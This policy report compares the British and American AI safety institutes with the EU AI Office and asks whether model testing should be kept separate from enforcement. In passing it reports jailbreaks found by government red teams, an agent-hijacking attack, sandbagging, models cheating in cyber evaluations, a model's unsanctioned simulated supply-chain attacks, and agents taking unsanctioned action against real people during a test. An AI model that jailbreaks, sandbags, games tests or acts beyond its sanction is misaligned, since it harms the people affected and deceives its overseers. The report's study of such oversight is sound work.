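# Should AI safety institutes be separate from regulators? The British, American and European models and what they mean for sharing information

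## AI safety institutes and regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024, and other governments did so later. Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, tests models much as the institutes do, but it also enforces the EU AI Act against the companies that make them. Whether a government combines testing with enforcement matters for sharing information, because testers in different countries want to compare findings, and a company may object more to this when one of the testers can fine it.

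### One model, from access to report

Before 2023, a government that wanted to know what a new model could do mostly had to ask the company that made it. According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies briefed officials on the risks, then committed at Bletchley to independent testing of their latest models. No British law required them to keep this commitment. In *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025), the director of the British institute (UK AISI) said that companies hand over unreleased models because they want to learn of dangers in their own software.

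UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express explained in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. For example, the American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The Indian Express in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

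The testers then gave the model two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. In multi-step simulations, it has to chain many such steps together, as an intruder in a real network would. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI's name since 2025) found continued improvement on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulations. It published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

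UK AISI did not pass or fail the model. Anthropic had decided to hold it back before the findings appeared, and UK AISI could not have forced the company to release it or to withhold it.

Other tests target a model's safeguards, the features that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. The Indian Express describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied. The same red team (a group that plays the attacker) needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

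Much of what an institute learns never appears in a public report. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. The argument about sharing information with regulators is mostly about these private exchanges. A company has much more reason to worry about EU regulators receiving a list of working attacks on its unreleased model than about them reading a published blog post.

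### Measuring, setting standards, deciding and punishing

If a test shows that a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network in three runs out of ten, that result measures a risk. Setting a standard means stating what a careful developer ought to do, such as running that simulation before every release. Somebody must still decide whether three in ten is acceptable, and no test can settle that, because the answer depends on what the model is good for, who will be able to use it and how much danger the public should bear. Punishment applies only when a developer has broken a rule that binds it. These four tasks are easy to confuse because people can mistake a bad test result for a ruling against the model, or a published standard for a law.

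The three jurisdictions look most alike in measurement, since each has a public body for it. Britain has UK AISI. The American counterpart is a center within NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses the models of America's adversaries. The EU's body is the AI Office, which develops its own evaluation tools and benchmarks. It also decides which models count as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models, whose providers have extra duties.

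The differences begin with standards. In 2024, British work on formal AI standards was based at the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads, and UK AISI has since moved closer to that field. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offered to help developers work out practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not want to "mandate requirements". The American center takes a similar approach. On 16 October 2026, it and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* that these include restricting an agent's network access to a strict list of permitted addresses and resuming a training run only when senior leadership accepts the risk.

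The AI Office also draws up voluntary codes of practice with developers and scientists. Developers can follow a code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't must show it in some other, more burdensome way. A European code would carry more weight than an American guideline with the same wording, because the AI Office can also enforce the Act.

In Britain, the company that made a model decides whether it is acceptable. The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or hold responsibility for release decisions. That position had not changed by October 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", in a speech that Tech.eu covered in *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).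 He would hardly need to appeal to developers if he had the power to stop a release.

American developers also decide for themselves whether their models are acceptable. In the autumn of 2026, several of them agreed with President Trump to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, in Hindustan Times, describes the standards in that agreement as voluntary. The federal government does judge whether models are acceptable when it is the customer. According to NIST, the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, to support evaluation during procurement. A developer whose model does badly in that evaluation might lose a contract but could still sell the model to everyone else.

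In the EU, too, a developer needs no licence to release a model, but the EU differs in having a public body that can find that a model already on the market breaks the law. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include investigating possible infringements and asking providers to take corrective action.

The three bodies differ most in their power to punish. The AI Office can apply sanctions under the AI Act. UK AISI cannot punish anyone, and Britain has no single AI statute for another body to enforce, as Raconteur noted in *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Sector bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority publish guidance for their own industries. The government has announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, but it has not proposed that UK AISI enforce them. Infosecurity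 Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* gives the first details. The American center cannot impose penalties either. An American developer that deceives its customers may have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission under general consumer law, but that is very different from being held accountable for the result of a safety test.

Because the European design includes penalties, it changes how evaluations can be used. If UK AISI and the AI Office ran the same simulation on the same model and got the same result, both would gain information, but the AI Office's evaluation might also be a step in an investigation, because the Commission counts evaluations among the ways the Office looks into infringements.

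### Why the AI Office stood outside the "first wave"

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the standard description of the institutes. It surveys the seven jurisdictions that then had a body of this kind and groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave with shared characteristics.

These institutes were governmental, which gave them money, standing and access to secrets. The British government had argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The institutes were also technical. Researchers shaped how they worked, and the British and American institutes recruited some well-known ones, among them Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback. They focused on the safety of advanced AI and left the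 rest of AI policy to other departments. They had no regulatory powers, meaning legal authority to demand information or access, order changes, restrict a product or impose penalties. Araujo and colleagues thought that lacking these powers had spared the institutes bureaucratic burdens and political trouble.

Unlike the other traits, this one describes something the institutes lacked, at a time when the oldest of them was less than a year old. Araujo and colleagues were careful to write that first-wave institutes had typically not received hard powers "so far". A survey of three young bodies can establish that they had no regulatory powers, but not that a technical, governmental body for advanced AI would stop being a safety institute if it acquired some.

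They classed the AI Office as contemporary with the first wave but distinct from it, because it had a much broader and stronger mandate and was the only body in the survey whose work fed explicitly into a regulatory process. They also found that its daily work had much in common with that of the institutes. The Office had a unit for AI safety, treated evaluations as a core task, formed partnerships with the institutes and represented the EU among them. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, likewise describe regulation as the Office's primary mandate and institute-like work as an addition to it.

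According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and supports the governance bodies of the member states in their tasks. Araujo and colleagues therefore overstated the contrast when they wrote that the Office regulates the whole AI market in the European Union. The contrast still holds for the question in this report, because the Office regulates the companies whose models the institutes test.

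The Office is one body, but "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" are separate units among its six, so the choice between joining and separating the functions can come up again inside a single institution. Having separate units does not by itself create a firewall, a legal or organisational barrier that keeps information held by scientific staff from enforcement staff, because the units can still share offices and files.

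### The three bodies compared

Two of the three bodies have changed their names. The British one began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. It has been the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, according to its note to readers of *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), and has since presented the new name as reflecting a "more focused remit". The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced its reform into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was CAISSI, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing, as ExecutiveGov explained in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

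| | UK AISI | US center | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | European AI Office |
| Beginning | November 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government policy, without a statute of its own | Executive decision | EU AI Act |
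| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to evaluate models and request information |
| Power to sanction | None | None | Yes |
| Budget or staff | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | About $10m for 2026 | More than 125 staff |

The British and European figures in the last row are official figures from the AI Security Institute and the European Commission. The American figure comes from The Indian Express and matches the $10m that Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024/2025, when the US institute had around a dozen staff.

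The staff numbers are not directly comparable. The hundred at UK AISI are all technical staff, and it has policy and operations teams as well. The AI Office's 125 include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and they also cover robotics, health and the promotion of AI in European industry. The AI Office has the most legal power of the three bodies, but it probably has fewer people who can test a frontier model than UK AISI, which has no legal power. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU would reach the forefront of evaluation work without British and American partners, given its resources, its talent and its access to the top companies. The AI Act has since solved the access problem, at least on paper, by giving the AI Office a legal right to examine models. That right is of limited use if the office cannot hire people to do the work, which is one reason it would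 want to hear what the other two bodies have found.

When the body that tests a model can also punish its maker, the government gains a tester that does not depend on the company's goodwill and whose bad findings can lead to an order. But companies may volunteer less if they expect test results to be used as evidence against them. Both effects extend to testers in other countries. Suppose UK AISI finds a weakness in an American model to which the developer gave it access voluntarily, and tells the AI Office. The AI Office can then open an investigation, and the developer can respond by giving UK AISI less next time. Variengien and Martinet warned in 2024 that differences between legal mandates could keep the institutes from sharing data freely. The American center has a further reason to hesitate, because NIST gives it the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary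 regulation" by foreign governments. Yet if the institutes withhold such a finding from the AI Office, the only one of the three bodies that could compel the company to fix the fault may not learn of it.

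## The case for a scientific body without regulatory power

### What the founders wrote

In a founding paper of November 2023, the British government gave its new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and help companies, governments, academics and the public share information. The government also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests or conditions of release.

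The British government gave detailed reasons for wanting a public tester. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". The government said much less about why the institute should lack regulatory power, noting only that it would complement Britain's approach to regulation and avoid duplicating existing bodies' work. Much of the case for separation therefore comes from later statements and outside writers, and parts of it are only implicit in how the institutes work.

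The American institute's main purpose at the start was to design and run the tests in a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had already negotiated with AI companies, a former adviser recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. In May 2024 NIST published a strategic vision for the institute based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. That July the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that it was building tests to run on new models before release and that all the leading developers had committed to work with it (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*). Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) reported that the institute would rely on companies to show "what's under the hood",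 but could only encourage them to do so because it was not a regulator. In August NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on reducing their risks.

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that dangers were now emerging while companies were still developing a model. Even so, it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and offered to help them with best practice instead. This had been the British position since the institute's founding three years earlier, and it had survived a change of governing party.

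### Candour

Developers know things about their models that an outsider would struggle to discover by testing alone, such as how a safeguard works or where it failed in the company's own trials. The argument from candour runs as follows:

1. Governments need information about new models that only the developers have.
2. A developer will tell less to a body that can use the information to punish it.
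3. An institute without regulatory power cannot punish a developer.
4. Therefore such an institute will learn more than a regulator would.

The argument works only if the institute will not pass what it learns to somebody who can punish the developer, because a developer that fears punishment will care where its information ends up as well as who receives it first. The founding paper contains no such promise. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute would share its findings, where appropriate, with regulators and international partners. This was a small worry for developers at the time, because no British regulator had powers over frontier models as such. It is a larger worry now that the partners include the AI Office.

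There is good evidence that companies will share information with bodies that have no regulatory power. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working voluntarily with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, notes that the developers had provided "deep system access". It is harder to show that they would have told a regulator less. If companies cooperate mainly to learn of dangers in their own software, as UK AISI's director believes, they would have the same motive if a regulator did the testing.

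Critics can also object that such candour is selective. A company may disclose a bug it wants to fix but withhold a result that might delay a launch, and a body without legal powers cannot demand what is withheld. Defenders of separation can answer that the power to demand documents helps only officials who know which ones to ask for. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* lists the gap in knowledge between developers and governments among the difficulties of enforcing any AI law. An engineer who mentions in a meeting that a safeguard tends to fail in very long conversations gives testers a lead they might never have thought to request. Confidential reporting schemes for pilots rest on the same idea. This answers the objection for information that a company has no strong reason to hide, but it does little to bring out a result that might delay a launch.

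### Credible findings

When a regulator accuses a company of breaking the law, both want to win the case, so people discount what each says in its own favour. An institute without regulatory power brings no cases, which gives the public less reason to discount its findings.

The founders made only part of this argument. TIME reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told the Bletchley summit that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. The founding paper called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Both points favour public testing over testing by companies, but they apply equally to a regulator and an institute.

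Separation from the regulator may leave a scientific body freer to report uncertain results. If a test score can lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will attack the method, and testers will start to prefer tests that survive such attacks over tests that reveal more. The AI Security Institute, for example, has experimented with methods to detect sandbagging, in which a model downplays its own capabilities during testing. A scientist's report that a model might be sandbagging is useful even though a regulator would have trouble fining anybody on that basis.

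An institute that depends on voluntary access, however, risks losing it when it publishes a finding that a company dislikes. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, reports the fear that close ties with companies will undermine the institutes' impartiality, and calls the problem particularly tricky because the institutes need good relations with companies to get access. A regulator with a legal right to examine models would not risk losing access.

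UK AISI's defenders can point to its published findings, some of which were probably unwelcome to the companies concerned. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target by way of the software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The government's own announcements are gentler. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but added in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made". The published findings are some evidence that UK AISI doesn't suppress bad news about the companies it depends on, although outsiders cannot tell what it chose to leave out. They don't show whether it could be as frank about matters in which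 its own government has an interest.

### Speed

Frontier models change within months, and tests designed for one generation can be useless for the next. Binding requirements change slowly, because companies are entitled to know in advance what the law requires and to object before it changes. A body whose tests are not binding can replace a test as soon as it has a better one, so it should keep up with the technology better than a regulator.

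The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows how quickly testing methods change. In March 2026 the institute released a benchmark for whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run them. That summer it found that standard evaluations, which cap the computing power an agent may use, were misleading, because with a higher cap agents solved harder tasks and progress at the frontier appeared to move at a different speed. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a law had set a limit in 2025 on how well a model could score in one of those tests, officials would have had to revise the limit, the cap on computing power and the rules on what counts as a valid run, all within about a year. International standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years (Fort 2024, *The Role of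 AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*).

UK AISI also hired quickly. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute launched four months after the government began building the first team. By February 2024 it had hired another 23 researchers, and by May it had a technical team of more than 30. Araujo and colleagues partly attributed the first institutes' freedom from bureaucracy to their lack of regulatory powers.

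The American institute weakens this explanation. It had no regulatory powers either, yet a former staff member told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it was "slow to come on". The government announced it in the autumn of 2023 and appointed a director in February 2024, but it still had only around a dozen staff later that year. Britain's institute started with £100 million and the prime minister's personal backing. Money and political support probably explain more of the difference in hiring than legal form does. The argument that a body without regulatory power can change its tests more easily is stronger, because binding requirements are by nature harder to change. Even so, a regulator could keep its tests out of the law and require companies only to cooperate with them.

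Speed also carries risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Defenders of a light, fast institute hope to avoid additional procedure, but it might have prevented this incident.

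### Starting before there is a law

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* relates the new institutes to the Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in technology policy. Governments can change a technology's course while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is difficult. They can ease the dilemma by gathering evidence early. Voluntary testing needs no statute, so they can begin it at once, and legislators who wait for the results will write better laws.

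Britain moved quickly to create an institute without regulatory power. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, and the government published its founding paper a week later, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. A bill would have needed months in Parliament, and its drafters would have had to guess what it should contain. When the Tony Blair Institute considered a British AI bill, it wrote that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how best to evaluate future systems, and so about which legal requirements the country needed.

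But the Tony Blair Institute was discussing how to get a bill right, and did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to do without one. The argument supports starting without powers but not staying without them, and it gets weaker with every year of test results. The founding paper promised that a better understanding of AI would "inform our regulatory framework". Three years later Britain still has no statute on frontier models, and voluntary testing may have made that easier for ministers to accept.

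UK AISI's statement of October 2026 offers grounds for a reply. If the most serious risks have moved from the released model to the development process, a 2024 law built around pre-release tests would have targeted the wrong stage. This is a fair objection to the details of such a law, but it is less persuasive against a general power to demand information, which would have been as useful in 2026 as in 2024.

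### One adviser for many regulators

Banks, hospitals, broadcasters and employers can all use the same model, and in Britain they answer to different regulators. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes how four of them (the financial, data protection, competition and communications regulators) pool resources in a joint forum to coordinate their work on digital services, including AI. Few regulators could afford a team able to test frontier models, and building one for each would be wasteful. A single scientific body can serve them all, and they may accept its advice more readily if it does not compete with them for jurisdiction. The Biden administration intended a similar role for the US institute, whose task The Washington Times (2024) described as providing regulators with technical guidance on AI.

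An adviser without regulatory powers can also influence binding rules indirectly. Fort points out that technical standards are mostly voluntary but become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. A test that UK AISI develops could become part of a financial rulebook in this way.

The argument is weak because those regulators may lack the power to act on the advice. The Financial Conduct Authority can act against a bank that uses a chatbot carelessly, but it has no general authority to make the chatbot's developer retrain the model. If UK AISI finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, there may be no British regulator for it to advise. A body can also advise others while holding regulatory power, as the AI Office does when it enforces the AI Act and supports the authorities of the member states. Defenders could plausibly reply that a regulator will always put its own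 cases ahead of other people's questions, but an underfunded institute would have to ration its help too.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

All five arguments are about producing knowledge, and an opponent could accept them all and still object that knowledge alone may change nothing. If UK AISI finds a dangerous capability the day before a launch, the developer may still launch. In the institute's founding paper, the British government said it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings by "taking action where governments identify potential risks", but it did not say what would happen if a company refused. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, wrote that the effectiveness of the American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained to be seen.

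Developers have since fixed several weaknesses that the institutes found. In 2025 the American center told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers showed that an attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's detection systems missed them. Anthropic restructured those safeguards because a patch for the single exploit would not have stopped similar ones.

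The time UK AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The UK government claims that the institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". Some of the improvement surely comes from that work, but developers also run their own red teams, and the figure doesn't separate the institute's contribution from theirs.

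These cases show that companies can act on a finding without being ordered to, but acting was easy. OpenAI would have wanted to fix a flaw that let strangers take over customers' computers whoever had found it, because such a flaw is bad for business. The accounts of the repairs come mostly from the companies and from governments with an institute to promote. A harder case would be one in which acting on a finding meant delaying a profitable model by six months while competitors went ahead. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview is not such a case, because it came before UK AISI published anything.

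Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues instead that buyers can act when developers do not. It defends voluntary public testing with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Testing found these models less secure than comparable American ones, and publishing the result warned companies and professionals to take extra care before building them into their systems. The warning was useful whether or not DeepSeek responded. This approach works when the people at risk are the customers, but it works badly for the dangers the institutes were mainly set up to study, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease could not have protected themselves by buying a different model.

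### The precedent of accident investigation

The British government cited cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety as parallels to its institute's role in sharing information. Transport offers a closer precedent for separating fact-finding from enforcement. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads and waterways. The Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies make and enforce the rules.

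Before 1967 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares, also investigated their crashes. Congress then created the National Transportation Safety Board but housed it in the new Department of Transportation alongside the FAA. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress moved the safety board out of the department. It explained in the Act that a proper investigation may have to criticise the agencies that regulate transport or their officials, and that no federal body can do that properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from them. If a badly designed door causes a crash, for example, investigators must examine the door's certification as well as its design.

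The Board can enter an accident site, take and test wreckage, inspect records and compel testimony by subpoena. It lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical staff but keeps their lawyers out. It determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft, write a safety rule or fine an airline for the failing that caused the crash. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to treat an investigation as the start of a lawsuit.

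The National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations take effect only if somebody adopts them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. The Board also publishes its recommendations, so a regulator that ignores one will have to explain itself if the same kind of accident happens again.

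The Board's investigators correctly identified a dangerous fault in the DC-10's cargo door, but their independence did not get it fixed. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land. The Board found that ground staff could close the door without properly latching it, and within a month it recommended that the FAA require a safer lock and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA issued no binding order and left the manufacturer to arrange changes with the airlines. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

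The precedent is an imperfect fit for AI safety institutes. Congress said it separated the Board from the regulators so that the Board could criticise them, not to gain the trust of airlines. Britain has no regulator of frontier models for UK AISI to criticise. That reason applies better in the European Union, where the AI Office might have to investigate a disaster involving a model it had examined and left on the market.

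The Board investigates accidents that have already happened, so nobody disputes that something went wrong. An institute testing an unreleased model has to predict harm that may never occur, and a developer can reasonably disagree with the prediction. Britain and the United States are now paying some attention to past events too. The American center's voluntary practices of October 2026 define near-misses as well as incidents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In Britain, the planned amendments to the cybersecurity bill are meant to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", Infosecurity Magazine reports. A body that did those reviews would resemble the Board more closely than UK AISI does when it tests a new model.

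The largest difference between UK AISI and the US National Transportation Safety Board is how they get evidence. UK AISI relies on developers agreeing to show it new models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs from British testers. Congress gave the Board no power to punish, but the Board does not need an airline's consent to obtain a flight recorder.

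## The case for one body that both evaluates and enforces

People who want a single body to test AI models and enforce the law would let it obtain evidence without consent, as the US National Transportation Safety Board can. Unlike the Board, it could also order changes and impose penalties, so a developer would have to act when a test found something dangerous.

Supporters of a single body also argue that enforcement needs technical staff. Suppose a developer sends a regulator a long report concluding that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. A lawyer can check that the report covers every topic the law lists, but someone who has run such tests might notice that the developer gave the model only one attempt at each task, which makes any model look less capable than it is. A regulator without such a person has to take the company's word. The FAA, for example, left much of the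 certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and FAA staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

The European Commission has mainly stressed access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out in May 2026 that, until August, the AI Office could examine a new model only if the company offered it. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

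### The Ada Lovelace Institute on voluntary testing

Six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI, concluded in *Safety first?* (2024) that voluntary testing was not working. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations in industry, civil society and academia, and to experts on safety procedures in sectors such as pharmaceuticals.

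They found that government testers could usually use a model only through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, and could not examine its training data. Even a thorough test might cover the wrong version. A small change to a product can alter a model's behaviour or override its safety features, so a company could show the testers one version and sell the public another. Many of the evaluators they interviewed also thought current tests suited companies better than regulators or the public. Companies had commercial reasons to look for faults that would embarrass them, and less reason to look for harms to society.

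The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection was that UK AISI could neither block a release nor attach conditions to it. It compared this to testing a new drug by standards that only the manufacturer had set, and wrote that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It wanted Parliament to let UK AISI and sector regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and stop the release of products that appeared too unsafe. UK AISI would have gained enforcement powers but shared them with other bodies.

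People who run evaluations are well placed to say how much access they get and who chooses the tests, but less able to say what a regulator would have achieved, since the EU's powers did not yet apply. The Institute did not say how many of its interviewees held each view. Some of the complaints are out of date, because by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the British and American institutes deeper access. Both companies fixed weaknesses that those institutes found, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that testing means nothing without approval powers.

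Two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's arguments are also in tension. It held that existing tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, partly because developers can train a model on the test questions and partly because a laboratory result is weak evidence of how a product behaves in use. Its later research kept to this view. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Andrew Strait, an associate director, telling policymakers who use such tests to be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone". Yet UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reported that the same research suggested regulators might block releases that appear unsafe. If the tests are so unreliable, a regulator that blocks a model because of one may well be wrong.

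A drug company has to show that its product is safe and that it works, so weak evidence counts against the product. If AI developers had to do the same, which EU law does not require, a regulator could refuse a model without having much confidence in any single test.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Because the provider needs no licence, the Commission itself has to find any problems with the model and then act on them.

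Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its latest model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help. It may first discuss the developer's tests and safeguards with the company in a structured dialogue. The Commission can then request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that the Act requires the developer to draw up and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

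The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate compliance only if the developer's information is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and it can do so without first requesting information.

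A scientific panel of 60 experts (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026) can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. This is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Office decides whether to open an evaluation, with or without an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work, but the panel cannot issue orders or fines.

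The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to run the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice of expert if it gives reasons. The independence rules could be difficult to apply strictly, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

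The testers can get much deeper access than the API access that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised. The Commission may ask for the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves). It may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, it can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which questions the testers asked.

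If the tests show that the model can carry out the attack after all, the European Commission can use *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The law therefore links enforcement to testing, and the Commission could not request these measures if it could not test models. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.

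The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest EU law comes to the power to block releases that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. But the Commission can use this power before a launch only if it already knows enough about the model.

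Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a developer for refusing information, access or a requested measure, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for refusing information or access.

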